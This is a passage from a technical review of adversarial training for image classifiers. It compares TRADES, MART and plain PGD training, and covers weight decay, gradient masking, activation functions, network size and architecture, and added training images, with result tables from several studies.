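Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with each of three losses, using early stopping and a weight decay of 5e-4 throughout. They tested the networks with both versions of Auto-PGD and with MultiTargeted, a PGD attack that targets the wrong classes one at a time. TRADES reached 51.91% robust accuracy, compared with 50.80% for plain PGD training. With 500,000 extra unlabelled images, TRADES reached 59.45% and plain training 58.41%. MART matched TRADES without the extra images, at 51.93%, but with them it scored 58.25%, slightly below plain training.

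TRADES leads by about 1.1 points, more than four times the standard deviation of repeated plain runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The protocol slightly favors TRADES because its result is the better of two runs, chosen on validation images, while the plain result is an average of ten. Given that standard deviation, this selection adds at most about 0.13 points on average.

The code also came close to earlier results for both methods. A WRN-34-20 with plain training scored 52.91%, against 53.38% for Rice and colleagues' network, and TRADES with extra images came within 0.02 points of a published network. A faulty implementation of either method is therefore unlikely to explain the lead.

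Because TRADES changes the training attack as well as the loss that updates the weights, Gowal and colleagues varied the two separately. One of their attacks climbs the margin loss, which is the highest wrong score minus the correct score. The PGD-40 test in this table also uses the margin loss:

| Training loss | Loss for the training attack | Clean | PGD-40 | Strong attacks | Strong attacks, extra images |
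|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Cross-entropy (standard) | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Plain | Divergence | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% | 56.89% |
| Plain | Margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% | 55.18% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 54.19% | 52.76% | 58.98% |
| TRADES | Divergence (standard) | 82.74% | 53.85% | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 54.47% | 51.28% | 57.82% |

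When TRADES and plain adversarial training both use the cross-entropy attack, TRADES leads by 1.96 points without extra images and by 0.57 with them. Its advantage therefore comes from the loss that updates the weights. Plain adversarial training does worse with the TRADES attack than with the cross-entropy attack.

Plain training does best under PGD-40 when it uses the margin-loss attack, but the resulting network's accuracy is almost six points lower under the stronger attacks. PGD-40 maximizes the same loss as the training attack, so the high score probably reflects resistance to that particular attack.

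### The lead is smaller under PGD

Plain training and TRADES, in their standard forms, are tied under PGD-40 in the table above. The results of Pang and colleagues have the same pattern. This table gives TRADES's lead in points, with a weight decay of 5e-4 for both methods:

| Network | PGD | Strong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, Gowal and colleagues | −0.02 | 1.11 |
| WRN-28-10 with extra images, Gowal and colleagues | −0.35 | 1.04 |
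| ResNet-18, Pang and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| WRN-34-10, Pang and colleagues | 0.81 | 1.64 |
| WRN-34-20, Pang and colleagues | −0.17 | 0.96 |

In all five cases, TRADES compares better with plain PGD training under the stronger attacks than under the PGD attack, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Plain PGD training may fit the network slightly to the PGD attack. Rice and colleagues compared the two methods only under that attack, so their choice probably made TRADES's advantage look smaller, in addition to the effect of the lower weight decay.

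### One change in weight decay reverses the ranking

Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with both values of weight decay, as a check on whether their findings for plain training carried over. These are their results at a perturbation limit of 8/255, with train-mode batch normalization during the attack:

| Network | Weight decay | Clean, plain | Clean, TRADES | AutoAttack, plain | AutoAttack, TRADES |
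|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 2e-4 | 86.14% | 84.50% | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| WRN-34-10 | 5e-4 | 86.07% | 84.04% | 52.19% | 53.83% |
| WRN-34-20 | 2e-4 | 86.73% | 84.50% | 49.03% | 51.18% |
| WRN-34-20 | 5e-4 | 86.97% | 85.87% | 53.26% | 54.22% |

When both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES leads in every row. But if plain training uses a weight decay of 5e-4 and TRADES uses 2e-4, as in Rice's comparison, plain training leads by 1.25 points on WRN-34-10 and 2.08 on WRN-34-20. If the values are swapped, TRADES leads by more than five points. Weight decay has a larger effect than the choice of loss, so correcting it for only one method can put either one ahead.

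The size of TRADES's lead depends on the weight decay, even when both methods use the same value. Raising the weight decay helps plain training more than it helps TRADES, so the lead shrinks from 2.22 to 1.64 points on WRN-34-10 and from 2.15 to 0.96 on WRN-34-20. Comparing both methods at 2e-4 would therefore exaggerate the benefit of TRADES over well-tuned plain training.

Smaller differences, such as how the training attack starts, could remain in these comparisons because Pang and colleagues based their networks on the released code of both TRADES and Rice's group.

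#### The retrained network and the released one

The gain from retraining TRADES depends on which older network is the baseline. At the perturbation limit in the TRADES code, 0.031, Pang and colleagues got 51.85% when they trained with the old weight decay and an average of 54.28% over five runs with the new one, a gain of 2.4 points. The gain is only 1.2 points over the network that the TRADES group released, which scores 53.08%.

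The retrained baseline may have done worse than the released network because it trained for longer. A network with low weight decay starts to overfit earlier, so the original 76 epochs may have suited a weight decay of 2e-4 better than the 110 epochs used for retraining.

At the slightly larger standard limit of 8/255, the five-run average was 53.94%, or 0.34 points lower. This mismatch could account for a third of a one-point lead, though it wouldn't matter for a five-point gain. In single runs on WRN-34-10, the difference between results at the two limits ranged from −0.32 to 0.84 points, so subtracting a fixed correction from a published result isn't reliable.

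### More robustness, or less clean accuracy?

TRADES had lower clean accuracy in every equal comparison above, which raises the question of whether plain training could buy the same robustness at the same price. One way to try is to train with a larger perturbation limit than the test uses. The network then has to resist stronger perturbations, which usually costs clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues did this for both methods and tested every network at 8/255:

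| Training | Training limit | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| Plain | 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 90.16% | 58.72% |
| Plain | 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| TRADES | 8.8/255 | 82.93% | 52.80% | 86.86% | 59.21% |
| TRADES | 9.6/255 | 81.85% | 52.50% | 85.79% | 58.64% |

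Without extra images, plain adversarial training at 9.6/255 comes within 0.10 points of standard TRADES in robust accuracy and has 0.86 points higher clean accuracy. The original lead of TRADES could therefore come mostly from a different balance between clean and robust accuracy.

However, TRADES can use a larger limit too. According to the study's main text, TRADES did not improve similarly with larger limits, but the appendix reports 52.80% at 8.8/255. That is 0.99 points above the best plain network, with clean accuracy 0.67 points lower. With extra images, larger limits make TRADES worse, and its best result is 0.68 points above the best plain one, with clean accuracy about one point lower.

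One way to compare these results is to divide the robust accuracy gained by the clean accuracy lost. With plain training, raising the limit to 9.6/255 added 1.01 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.25 points of clean accuracy, a ratio of about 0.8. Replacing plain training with standard TRADES in the same study gave a ratio of only about 0.5. In the networks that Pang and colleagues trained with eval-mode batch normalization, switching to TRADES gave about 1.0 on both wide networks but only 0.15 on ResNet-18. These ratios are imprecise, since clean accuracy varies by more than a point between repeated runs, but they don't show TRADES consistently achieving a higher ratio than a larger training limit does.

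On ResNet-18, plain adversarial training with label smoothing was about as robust as TRADES and had about one point more clean accuracy. With smoothing of 0.3, Pang and colleagues got 82.51% clean accuracy and 49.24% under AutoAttack. Their best TRADES result with the usual activation function was 81.45% and 49.06%. They did not use label smoothing with TRADES in this comparison, so it might improve as well.

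Comparing whole trade-off curves would require training each method at several strengths with the same recipe. Neither study did this. The original TRADES paper plotted such a curve by varying $\beta$, but only for TRADES on a small network, and tested it only with PGD-20.

### MART and masked gradients

MART's results depend much more on the attack than TRADES's do. The WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained with MART and extra images fell from 71.08% under PGD-20 to 60.63% under stronger attacks. Their best TRADES network of the same size, also trained with extra images, fell from 67.16% under PGD-40 to 65.87%. MART therefore appears almost four points better than TRADES under PGD, but it is more than five points worse under the stronger attacks.

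The TRADES network also used weight averaging and a different activation function, so the five-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the loss alone. Even so, the drop was much larger for MART (10.5 points) than for TRADES (1.3 points).

Masked gradients can affect which checkpoint researchers keep, as well as the final score. Researchers who choose the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on validation images may select an epoch in which PGD happens to work badly. Gowal and colleagues therefore recommend using stronger attacks on the validation images too.

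With the smaller network and no extra images, MART reached 51.93% robust accuracy and 80.51% clean accuracy, the latter more than four points below plain adversarial training. TRADES lost less clean accuracy for the same robustness. Stutz and colleagues, using early stopping, also found MART about as robust as plain adversarial training under AutoAttack.

### Unstable TRADES runs

TRADES can mask gradients too. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds, and found that some runs looked much more robust than they were:

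| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy was at least 8 points above its accuracy under Square Attack. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so its much greater success than PGD-10 is a clear sign of gradient masking. Someone choosing between these two networks by PGD-10 accuracy would pick the unstable one, even though its AutoAttack accuracy is about half that of the other.

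The problem depends heavily on ordinary settings. With a learning rate of 0.1, these were the numbers of unstable runs out of ten:

| $\beta$ | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At $\beta=3$ and a batch size of 128, reducing the learning rate to 0.01 eliminated the unstable runs. Small batches and high learning rates both make weight updates noisier, which might contribute to the instability.

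Li and colleagues kept the learning rate constant in these runs, unlike most TRADES recipes. When they added the usual learning rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150, all three runs at $\beta=1$ were still unstable, with average accuracy of 28.80% under PGD-10 and 4.82% under AutoAttack. None of the three runs at $\beta=3$ or the three at $\beta=6$ was unstable.

#### How the attack stops working

The TRADES penalty measures the difference between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, without using the correct label. The network can therefore reduce it either by becoming robust or by making the loss surface so irregular that the attack can't find a perturbation that changes the output much. In some unstable epochs, the network classified perturbed training images more accurately than clean ones.

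Li and colleagues tracked this with a measure of how far PGD is from having finished its search:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}=\epsilon\,\|g\|_1-\delta\cdot g$$

where $\delta$ is the final perturbation and $g$ is the gradient of the loss there. It estimates how much the loss could still rise within the limit if the loss were linear. For one pixel value at $\delta=+8$ levels, the measure is zero if the gradient is positive, because the attack has already gone as far as it can. If the gradient is negative, the measure is $16|g|$, because moving all the way to −8 should raise the loss. In unstable runs, FOSC rose suddenly while PGD-10 accuracy changed little.

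Some runs recovered without intervention after a large weight update. To trigger a similar recovery, Li and colleagues added random noise to the images in ten batches whenever FOSC passed a threshold, and did not save checkpoints whose FOSC was above it. For seeds that had produced unstable runs, these changes raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% of regular runs. Adversarial weight perturbation did not solve the problem.

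The finding matters little for the CIFAR-10 comparisons above, because only one of six runs there was unstable at $\beta=1$, and none were at $\beta=3$ or $\beta=6$. Gowal et al. and Pang et al. also used strong attacks for their final results, which would have exposed such a failure. The finding matters more when researchers lower $\beta$ to match another method's clean accuracy, especially on datasets with many classes. TRADES rarely failed at $\beta=6$, so the conclusion that nobody should fully trust ordinary TRADES as a baseline for multiclass problems is too broad.

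### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A much larger comparison also favors TRADES, though in a different setting. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers fine-tuning, in which adversarial training starts from a network already trained on other data. It tests both losses with 40 pretrained networks, six datasets and three ways of fine-tuning. Both losses use the same ten-step Auto-PGD attack on cross-entropy, with a limit of 4/255, and the paper tunes the hyperparameters instead of using one combination for every network.

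TRADES did better overall, and significantly better in the large networks (80 to 90 million parameters). The evaluation covers clean images, three kinds of adversarial perturbation, and common corruptions such as blur and noise. This overall advantage is useful to someone choosing a loss, but it doesn't necessarily mean TRADES would lead under AutoAttack at a single perturbation limit.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also reports that fine-tuning a robust network with a different loss from the one used in its pretraining can improve it. All five robustly pretrained networks had used plain adversarial training, so TRADES could have had an advantage on them simply because it was a different loss. This can't explain the overall result by itself, because the other 35 networks had no robust pretraining.

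The 2026 benchmark by Pan and Yao leaves out TRADES and MART, but it includes GAT, a single-step method that also changes the loss. On CIFAR-10, GAT's AutoAttack accuracy is 1.3 points lower than that of plain PGD training with weight averaging (49.15% vs. 50.49%), but its clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher (85.10% vs. 82.36%). On CIFAR-100, GAT has one of the highest clean accuracies in the benchmark, 65.52%, but its AutoAttack accuracy of 22.06% is among the lowest. GAT also uses a weaker training attack than plain PGD training, so its results can't be attributed to its loss alone.

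## Activation functions, width, depth and architecture (2020 onward)

Most of the CIFAR-10 networks compared so far use ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Activation functions sit between layers and make the network nonlinear. Replacing ReLU or using a larger network can change robust accuracy as much as a new loss does.

### Why ReLU's kink might weaken training

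The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Suppose a unit receives an input of −0.01 and one attack step would raise it to 0.04. The unit's output would rise from 0 to 0.04, but its slope at the starting point is exactly zero, so this change has no influence on the direction of the step. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, proposed smooth functions instead, such as parametric softplus:

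$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\big(1+e^{\alpha x}\big),\qquad f'(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

With their value of $\alpha=10$, the slope at −0.01 is about 0.48, so the unit affects the gradient before its input becomes positive.

To separate the effect on the attack from the effect on the weight updates, Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a single-step attack at 4/255 and at first changed only the backward pass. The network still computed its outputs with ReLU, but the program used the slope of softplus for the gradients. They tested with 200-step PGD:

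| Where softplus replaces ReLU | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Gradients for the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Gradients for the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both kinds of gradient | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| Everywhere, including the outputs | about the same | 38.7% |

Improving the gradients used to update the weights helped more than improving the gradients used to compute the attack. Adding a second attack step, which also strengthens the attack, gained only 0.6 points.

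SiLU, $x$ multiplied by its sigmoid, was the best function tested, with 42.3% robust and 69.7% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 9.3 points higher than ReLU's. Going by the softplus results, smoother gradients account for at most 3.9 of those points. Using softplus for the outputs as well as the gradients adds 1.8, and the remaining 3.6 come from some other difference between SiLU and softplus.

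A smooth function that outputs zero for all negative inputs, as ReLU does, still reached 40.3% robust accuracy, so SiLU's nonzero outputs for negative inputs can't be the main reason for its gain. ELU is smooth only when its parameter is 1. Raising the parameter to 2 lowered robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%, while a version that stays smooth lost only 0.5 points. This is good evidence that smoothness improves robustness, although ELU with a parameter of 2 also amplifies small negative inputs, which the smooth version doesn't.

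*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) disputes the importance of smoothness. It tests leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a constant $k$ instead of setting them to zero. The function has a kink for any $k$ below 1, but the kink becomes gentler as $k$ approaches 1. The gap between training and test accuracy was smaller with gentler kinks, much as it is smaller for smooth functions with lower curvature. A gentle bend may therefore matter more than the absence of a kink. But a smaller gap doesn't guarantee better test accuracy, because the network may just fit its training images less well.

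### Mixed results on CIFAR-10

SiLU and ELU did much worse than ReLU when Xie and colleagues moved to CIFAR-10, where they trained a ResNet-18 with a single-step attack and tested it with AutoAttack. Training errors were also higher than ReLU's, by 4.1 points for SiLU and 10.6 for ELU, so overfitting wasn't the problem. Two other smooth functions, Softplus and GELU, beat ReLU by 2.3 and 0.7 points.

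Two studies that trained with ten attack steps disagree with parts of this ranking. In the table, the ResNet-18 results come from Pang and colleagues and the WRN-28-10 results from Gowal and colleagues:

| Activation | ResNet-18, PGD-10 | WRN-28-10, strong attacks | WRN-28-10 with extra images, strong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 53.58% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| SiLU | – | 51.40% | 59.54% |
| Softplus | 54.30% | 50.61% | 57.83% |
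| Leaky ReLU | 53.25% | 51.00% | 58.55% |
| GELU | 52.21% | 50.66% | 59.37% |
| ELU | 52.08% | 49.20% | 56.48% |

SiLU is best in both columns that include it. Gowal and colleagues report gains of 0.8 points without extra images and 1.13 with them, but their detailed results show a gain of only 0.6 without extra images. GELU moves from fourth place to second when the extra images are added. Without extra images, ELU is clearly worse than the others, but most of the other differences are within the variation between repeated runs, so the rest of the order means little. The softplus results may not all be for the same function, since Xie and colleagues used both a plain version and a much sharper one with $\alpha=10$.

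Weight decay complicates the comparison further. In Pang and colleagues' tests, four activation functions (ELU, CELU, SELU and tanh) needed a tenth of the usual weight decay. Even then, ELU, the best of the four, was 1.5 points behind ReLU. ELU, CELU and tanh may need less weight decay because they are almost linear near zero, while ReLU bends at zero whatever the scale of its inputs. If weight decay also shrinks the learned scales in batch normalization, the inputs to these three functions get smaller and a network that uses them becomes more nearly linear. Neither study tested this explanation. Whatever the cause, comparing activations at one fixed weight decay favors the function for which researchers chose that value, which is usually ReLU.

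Softplus helps small networks more than large ones in Pang and colleagues' AutoAttack results:

| Network and training | ReLU | Softplus | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.06% | 50.51% | +0.92 |
| WRN-34-10, plain PGD | 52.19% | 52.70% | +0.53 |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 53.80% | 53.88% | −1.24 |
| WRN-34-20, plain PGD | 53.26% | 53.64% | −1.17 |
| WRN-34-20, TRADES | 54.39% | 54.21% | −0.92 |

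The 1.45-point gain on ResNet-18 is larger than TRADES's lead over plain training on the same network. On the wide networks, the change is at most about half a point, and clean accuracy usually drops.

On ImageNet, the gain from replacing ReLU with SiLU also shrinks as the network grows, though it stays large. The change added 9.3 points to ResNet-50, 6.6 to the three times deeper ResNet-152, and 4.9 to a network that was deeper and wider and used larger images.

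### Depth and width

Gowal and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of four depths and three widths with plain PGD training. These are their robust accuracies without extra images:

| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% | 51.79% | 51.78% |
| 34 | 51.18% | 51.12% | 52.91% |
| 40 | 51.89% | 52.18% | 53.19% |
| 46 | 52.02% | 52.74% | 53.24% |

The largest network is 2.44 points ahead of the smallest, or 2.73 when both train with extra images. The number of weights grows roughly in proportion to depth but with the square of width, so widening a network adds more weights than deepening it by the same factor. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 both took about five hours to train, and the deeper one was 0.96 points more robust, or 0.66 with extra images. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the deeper network led in both settings, but neighboring entries in the table can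 differ by chance. For example, WRN-34-15 scored slightly below the narrower WRN-34-10.

The way a network connects its layers can matter as much as its size. In a DenseNet, each layer in a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block. Pang and colleagues found that DenseNets had the best clean and robust accuracy among eleven hand-designed networks, a group that did not include Wide ResNets. Their DenseNet-121 had about a seventh as many parameters as WRN-34-10, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 0.61 points lower. (The paper's parameter counts are about four times those in other papers, so they are probably sizes in megabytes, but this doesn't affect the ratio.) Pang and colleagues warn that DenseNets may take longer to run.

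Singh and colleagues list ImageNet results for RobArch, a network family that came out of a study of ResNet design choices. Its small version has 26 million parameters and 44.12% robust accuracy, compared with 33.18% for an ordinary ResNet-50 with 25 million. But the small RobArch needs about 50% more arithmetic per image, and the two networks come from different papers with different training recipes, so the eleven-point gap can't be credited to the design alone.

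### Wider networks may need a stronger penalty

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) argue that using a fixed value of TRADES's $\beta$ can hide the benefit of width. They separate accuracy on clean images from resistance to perturbations, much as the derivation of TRADES does. They measure resistance by perturbation stability, the share of images whose prediction, right or wrong, stays the same under every allowed perturbation.

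At the usual $\beta=6$, increasing the width of a 34-layer network from 1 to 10 raised clean accuracy from 76.26% to 84.90% but lowered stability from 69.33% to 67.25%. Wu and colleagues then tried larger values. The table gives accuracy under PGD-20, averaged over three runs, and the clean accuracy of the widest network:

| $\beta$ | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 | Clean, width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
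| 6 | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% | 84.90% |
| 9 | 48.01% | 55.34% | 55.29% | 84.13% |
| 12 | 47.87% | 55.61% | 55.98% | 83.59% |
| 15 | 47.15% | 55.49% | 55.96% | 82.81% |
| 18 | 47.02% | 55.43% | 56.43% | 82.21% |
| 21 | 46.26% | 55.31% | 56.07% | 81.74% |

The best $\beta$ rises with width, from 9 to 12 to 18. At $\beta=6$, the network of width 5 looks slightly better than the network of width 10, but when each uses its best $\beta$, the wider network does better by 0.82 points. Researchers often tune a method on ResNet-18 and copy the settings to WRN-34-10, which may make the method look worse on the larger network than it is.

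Part of the gain is specific to PGD, however. Raising $\beta$ from 6 to 18 on WRN-34-10 increased robust accuracy by 2.06 points in a repeated PGD test, but by 1.38 under FAB and 0.40 under Square Attack. It also lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points, as raising $\beta$ usually does.

The theoretical explanation is weaker than the experiments. Wu and colleagues prove that, in a fully connected network whose weights stay close to their starting values, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is at most of order $\sqrt{mH}$, where $m$ is the width and $H$ the depth. Doubling the width raises this upper limit by about 41%, but that doesn't prove that the gradient itself grows. Wu and colleagues also measured larger gradients in wider networks during training, which is more direct evidence.

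To avoid searching for $\beta$ on every wide network, they tune it on a narrow one and record the ratio between the clean loss and the robustness penalty at the end of training. While training the wide network, they adjust $\beta$ automatically to keep that ratio. For WRN-34-10, this produced a $\beta$ of 16.43 and 56.46% accuracy under PGD-20, practically the same as the manual search, in 50 GPU hours instead of 192.

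The resulting network scored 54.73% under AutoAttack, 1.65 points above the released TRADES network but only 0.79 points above the average of the TRADES networks that Pang and colleagues retrained.

### Transformers and modern convolutional networks

Claims that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks also depend on how the baselines were trained. Singh and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues, who argued that the two are about equally robust when size and training are similar. With Bai's recipe, the transformer ViT-S reached 36.56% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, and ResNet-50 reached 35.54%. With other groups' recipes, the same ViT-S reached between 37.88% and 44.04%, a much larger range than the gap between the two architectures.

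Singh and colleagues separated architecture from training by adding one change to the recipe at a time. They began with random weights, random crops and 50 epochs of adversarial training. They then started from a network with ordinary training on the same images, added heavy augmentation, and finally extended adversarial training to 300 epochs. They also changed the stem, the part of the network that first processes the image. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares and converts each one in a single step, while a convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually through several small convolutions. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with each column adding to the one before:

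| Network | Basic recipe | Pre-training | Heavy augmentation | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| ViT-S, patch stem | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The recipe adds between 11.5 and 13.7 points to each network. The largest difference between architectures in any column is 8.3 points, and this gap depends heavily on the recipe. With convolutional stems, ViT-S is 2.1 points ahead of ConvNeXt-T after pre-training but 3.5 points behind once both use heavy augmentation. Longer training then reduces ConvNeXt-T's lead to 1.4 points. A comparison using only one of these recipes could therefore have favored either architecture.

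The order of the changes also matters. Heavy augmentation helped ConvNeXt-T after pre-training, but training with it from random weights failed. The augmentation step also includes label smoothing and weight averaging, so its gain doesn't come only from the altered images. Singh and colleagues saw little effect from averaging, however.

The convolutional stem helps more against attacks that the network did not train on. In the 300-epoch ConvNeXt-T, it raised accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack from 38.0% to 48.4%, but raised accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack used in training by only 0.9 points. Singh and colleagues did not determine why.

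Image size at test time is another easily overlooked setting. Their networks were trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels, but robust accuracy was highest at 256 or 288, by 0.2 to 2.2 points over 224. This is surprising because a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change.

An architecture that is more robust on ImageNet may not be more robust on CIFAR-10. At 8/255 on ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem had 29.6% robust accuracy, compared with 25.0% for XCiT-S, a transformer of similar size from Debenedetti and colleagues. After further adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt-T had 55.97% and XCiT-S 56.14%, though ConvNeXt-T's clean accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Both were trained on ImageNet first, so these results aren't comparable with those of networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

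### When a new method comes with a larger network

When a method is tested only on a larger network than earlier work used, its reported gain includes the effect of network size. Gowal and colleagues also report results at equal size, so the two effects can be separated. With extra unlabelled images, their WRN-70-16 reached 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, 6.35 points above the previous best result, which came from a WRN-28-10. Their own WRN-28-10 reached 62.80%, a gain of 3.27 points, so almost half of the improvement came from the larger network. Without extra images, size mattered much less, with a gain of 3.46 points on the larger network and 3.12 at equal size.

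The size effect can be larger on ImageNet. With 50 epochs and nearly the same recipe, Singh and colleagues got 46.5% from ConvNeXt-T (29 million parameters) and 52.3% from ConvNeXt-S (50 million). This 5.8-point gap equals the improvement they report over the best earlier small network.

Singh and colleagues' 5.8-point improvement, measured between networks of the same size, comes mostly from training rather than architecture. Debenedetti and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T had reached 44.40%. Singh's recipe raised the same architecture to 48.60%, a gain of 4.2 points. The convolutional stem added 0.9 points, and a third attack step in training added 0.7.

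### A small module tested in 2026

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* adds a module called A3 near the end of a network, which rescales activations by factors that depend on their strength and on a learned mask. During training, the module can weaken or amplify the activations, and two extra loss terms push the weakened version to perform better than the amplified one. The network uses only the weakened version at test time. A3 adds 0.27 million parameters to a ResNet-18 with 11.17 million, so the added size is unlikely to explain its gains.

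With plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, A3 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.28% to 47.28% on ResNet-18 and from 48.18% to 51.62% on WRN-34-10. These results are still 1.2 and 0.6 points below those of Pang and colleagues' plain networks from 2020. The baselines in the A3 experiments use the same weight decay as Pang's networks but cut the learning rate at epoch 75 of 100, which leaves 25 epochs for robust overfitting. A3 might also improve a stronger baseline, but these experiments don't show by how much.

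With the module switched off at test time, the ResNet-18 trained with A3 scored 46.72% under AutoAttack, so 2.44 points of the 3.00-point gain remained without any rescaling. Most of the gain therefore comes from the way the network was trained, including the extra losses. Switching the module back on raised accuracy by 7.1 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.56 under AutoAttack. The rescaling seems mainly to make PGD less effective, which is a sign of gradient masking.

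## Data augmentation, unlabelled images and generated images (2019 onward)

Adding training images can raise robust accuracy far more than enlarging the network. Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10, which raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 with plain PGD training by 7.6 points. In their comparison of network sizes, the largest network was only 2.4 points ahead of the smallest. Since 2021, researchers have mostly used generated images instead of photographs, and the highest scores on CIFAR-10 all depend on generated images.

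### Why robustness might need more data

Schmidt and colleagues gave a theoretical argument in 2018, using an artificial problem with two classes. In the first class, an image is a fixed pattern $\theta$ of $d$ pixel values, each +1 or −1, plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the second class, the pattern is $-\theta$. A simple learner can reverse the sign of the second-class images and then average all $n$ training images to get an estimate $w$ of $\theta$. It classifies a new image $x$ by the sign of $w\cdot x$.

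Each entry of $w$ is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. On a clean image these errors mostly cancel, because some raise the score of the correct class and others lower it. An attacker who can change every pixel value by $\epsilon$ lowers that score by

$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_1=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

so the errors no longer cancel. If they are large compared with the pattern, the sum is roughly $d\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, while the pattern itself contributes only $d$ to the correct score. The classifier therefore withstands the attack only if $n$ is larger than about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$.

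A single training image is enough to classify clean images as long as the noise level $\sigma$ is below about $d^{1/4}$. At that noise level, robust classification needs a number of images proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. The result shows that robustness can require more data, but it doesn't predict how much more CIFAR-10 would need, because photographs are far more complicated than the data in this model.

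### Labels from an ordinary classifier

If clean classification needs less data than robust classification, an ordinary classifier can label the extra images. Carmon and colleagues used this idea, called pseudo-labelling, in 2019. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and used it to score photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. They kept the highest-scoring images for each class, 500,000 in all, and labelled each with its predicted class. They then trained a second network on CIFAR-10 and the newly labelled images with TRADES. The first network doesn't need to be robust because it only labels unperturbed images.

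Gowal and colleagues rebuilt the extra set in three sizes, following the same procedure with a different classifier. They trained a WRN-28-10 on each:

| Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| 500,000, Carmon's set | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 200,000, rebuilt | 90.95% | 57.29% |
| 500,000, rebuilt | 90.68% | 59.12% |
| 1,000,000, rebuilt | 91.00% | 58.89% |

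Rebuilding the 500,000-image set added 0.71 points. This gain is probably real, because repeated runs with Carmon's set had a standard deviation of 0.25 points. Moving to a million images lowered the result by 0.23 points, which is small enough to be chance. Gowal and colleagues call this move detrimental, but it is safer to conclude that the second half-million images didn't help. The classifier gave those images lower scores, so fewer of them probably show one of the ten classes.

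The ratio of labelled to unlabelled images in each batch also matters. With equal numbers of each, training uses each CIFAR-10 image about 200 times and each extra image about 20 times. Switching to a 3:7 ratio, which changes these counts to about 120 and 28, added 0.95 points. Changing either the classifier or the ratio helped nearly as much as replacing plain PGD training with TRADES, which gained 1.04 points with the same extra images. Results from two papers that both use 500,000 unlabelled images may therefore not be comparable.

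### Augmentation needed weight averaging

Augmentation alters the images already in the training set. The usual recipe includes only random crops and horizontal flips. Rice and colleagues found in 2020 that two stronger forms, cutout and mixup, did not meaningfully improve on early stopping.

The main benefit of strong augmentation is steadier robust accuracy late in training. Early stopping hid this benefit because it keeps only the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. Weight averaging can take advantage of the steadier period, as Rebuffi and colleagues found with mixup.

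In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues got their best results from CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. With CutMix and weight averaging, a WRN-70-16 reached 60.07% robust accuracy without outside images. This was 2.93 points more than Gowal's network of the same size, which also used weight averaging, so averaging alone doesn't explain the gain.

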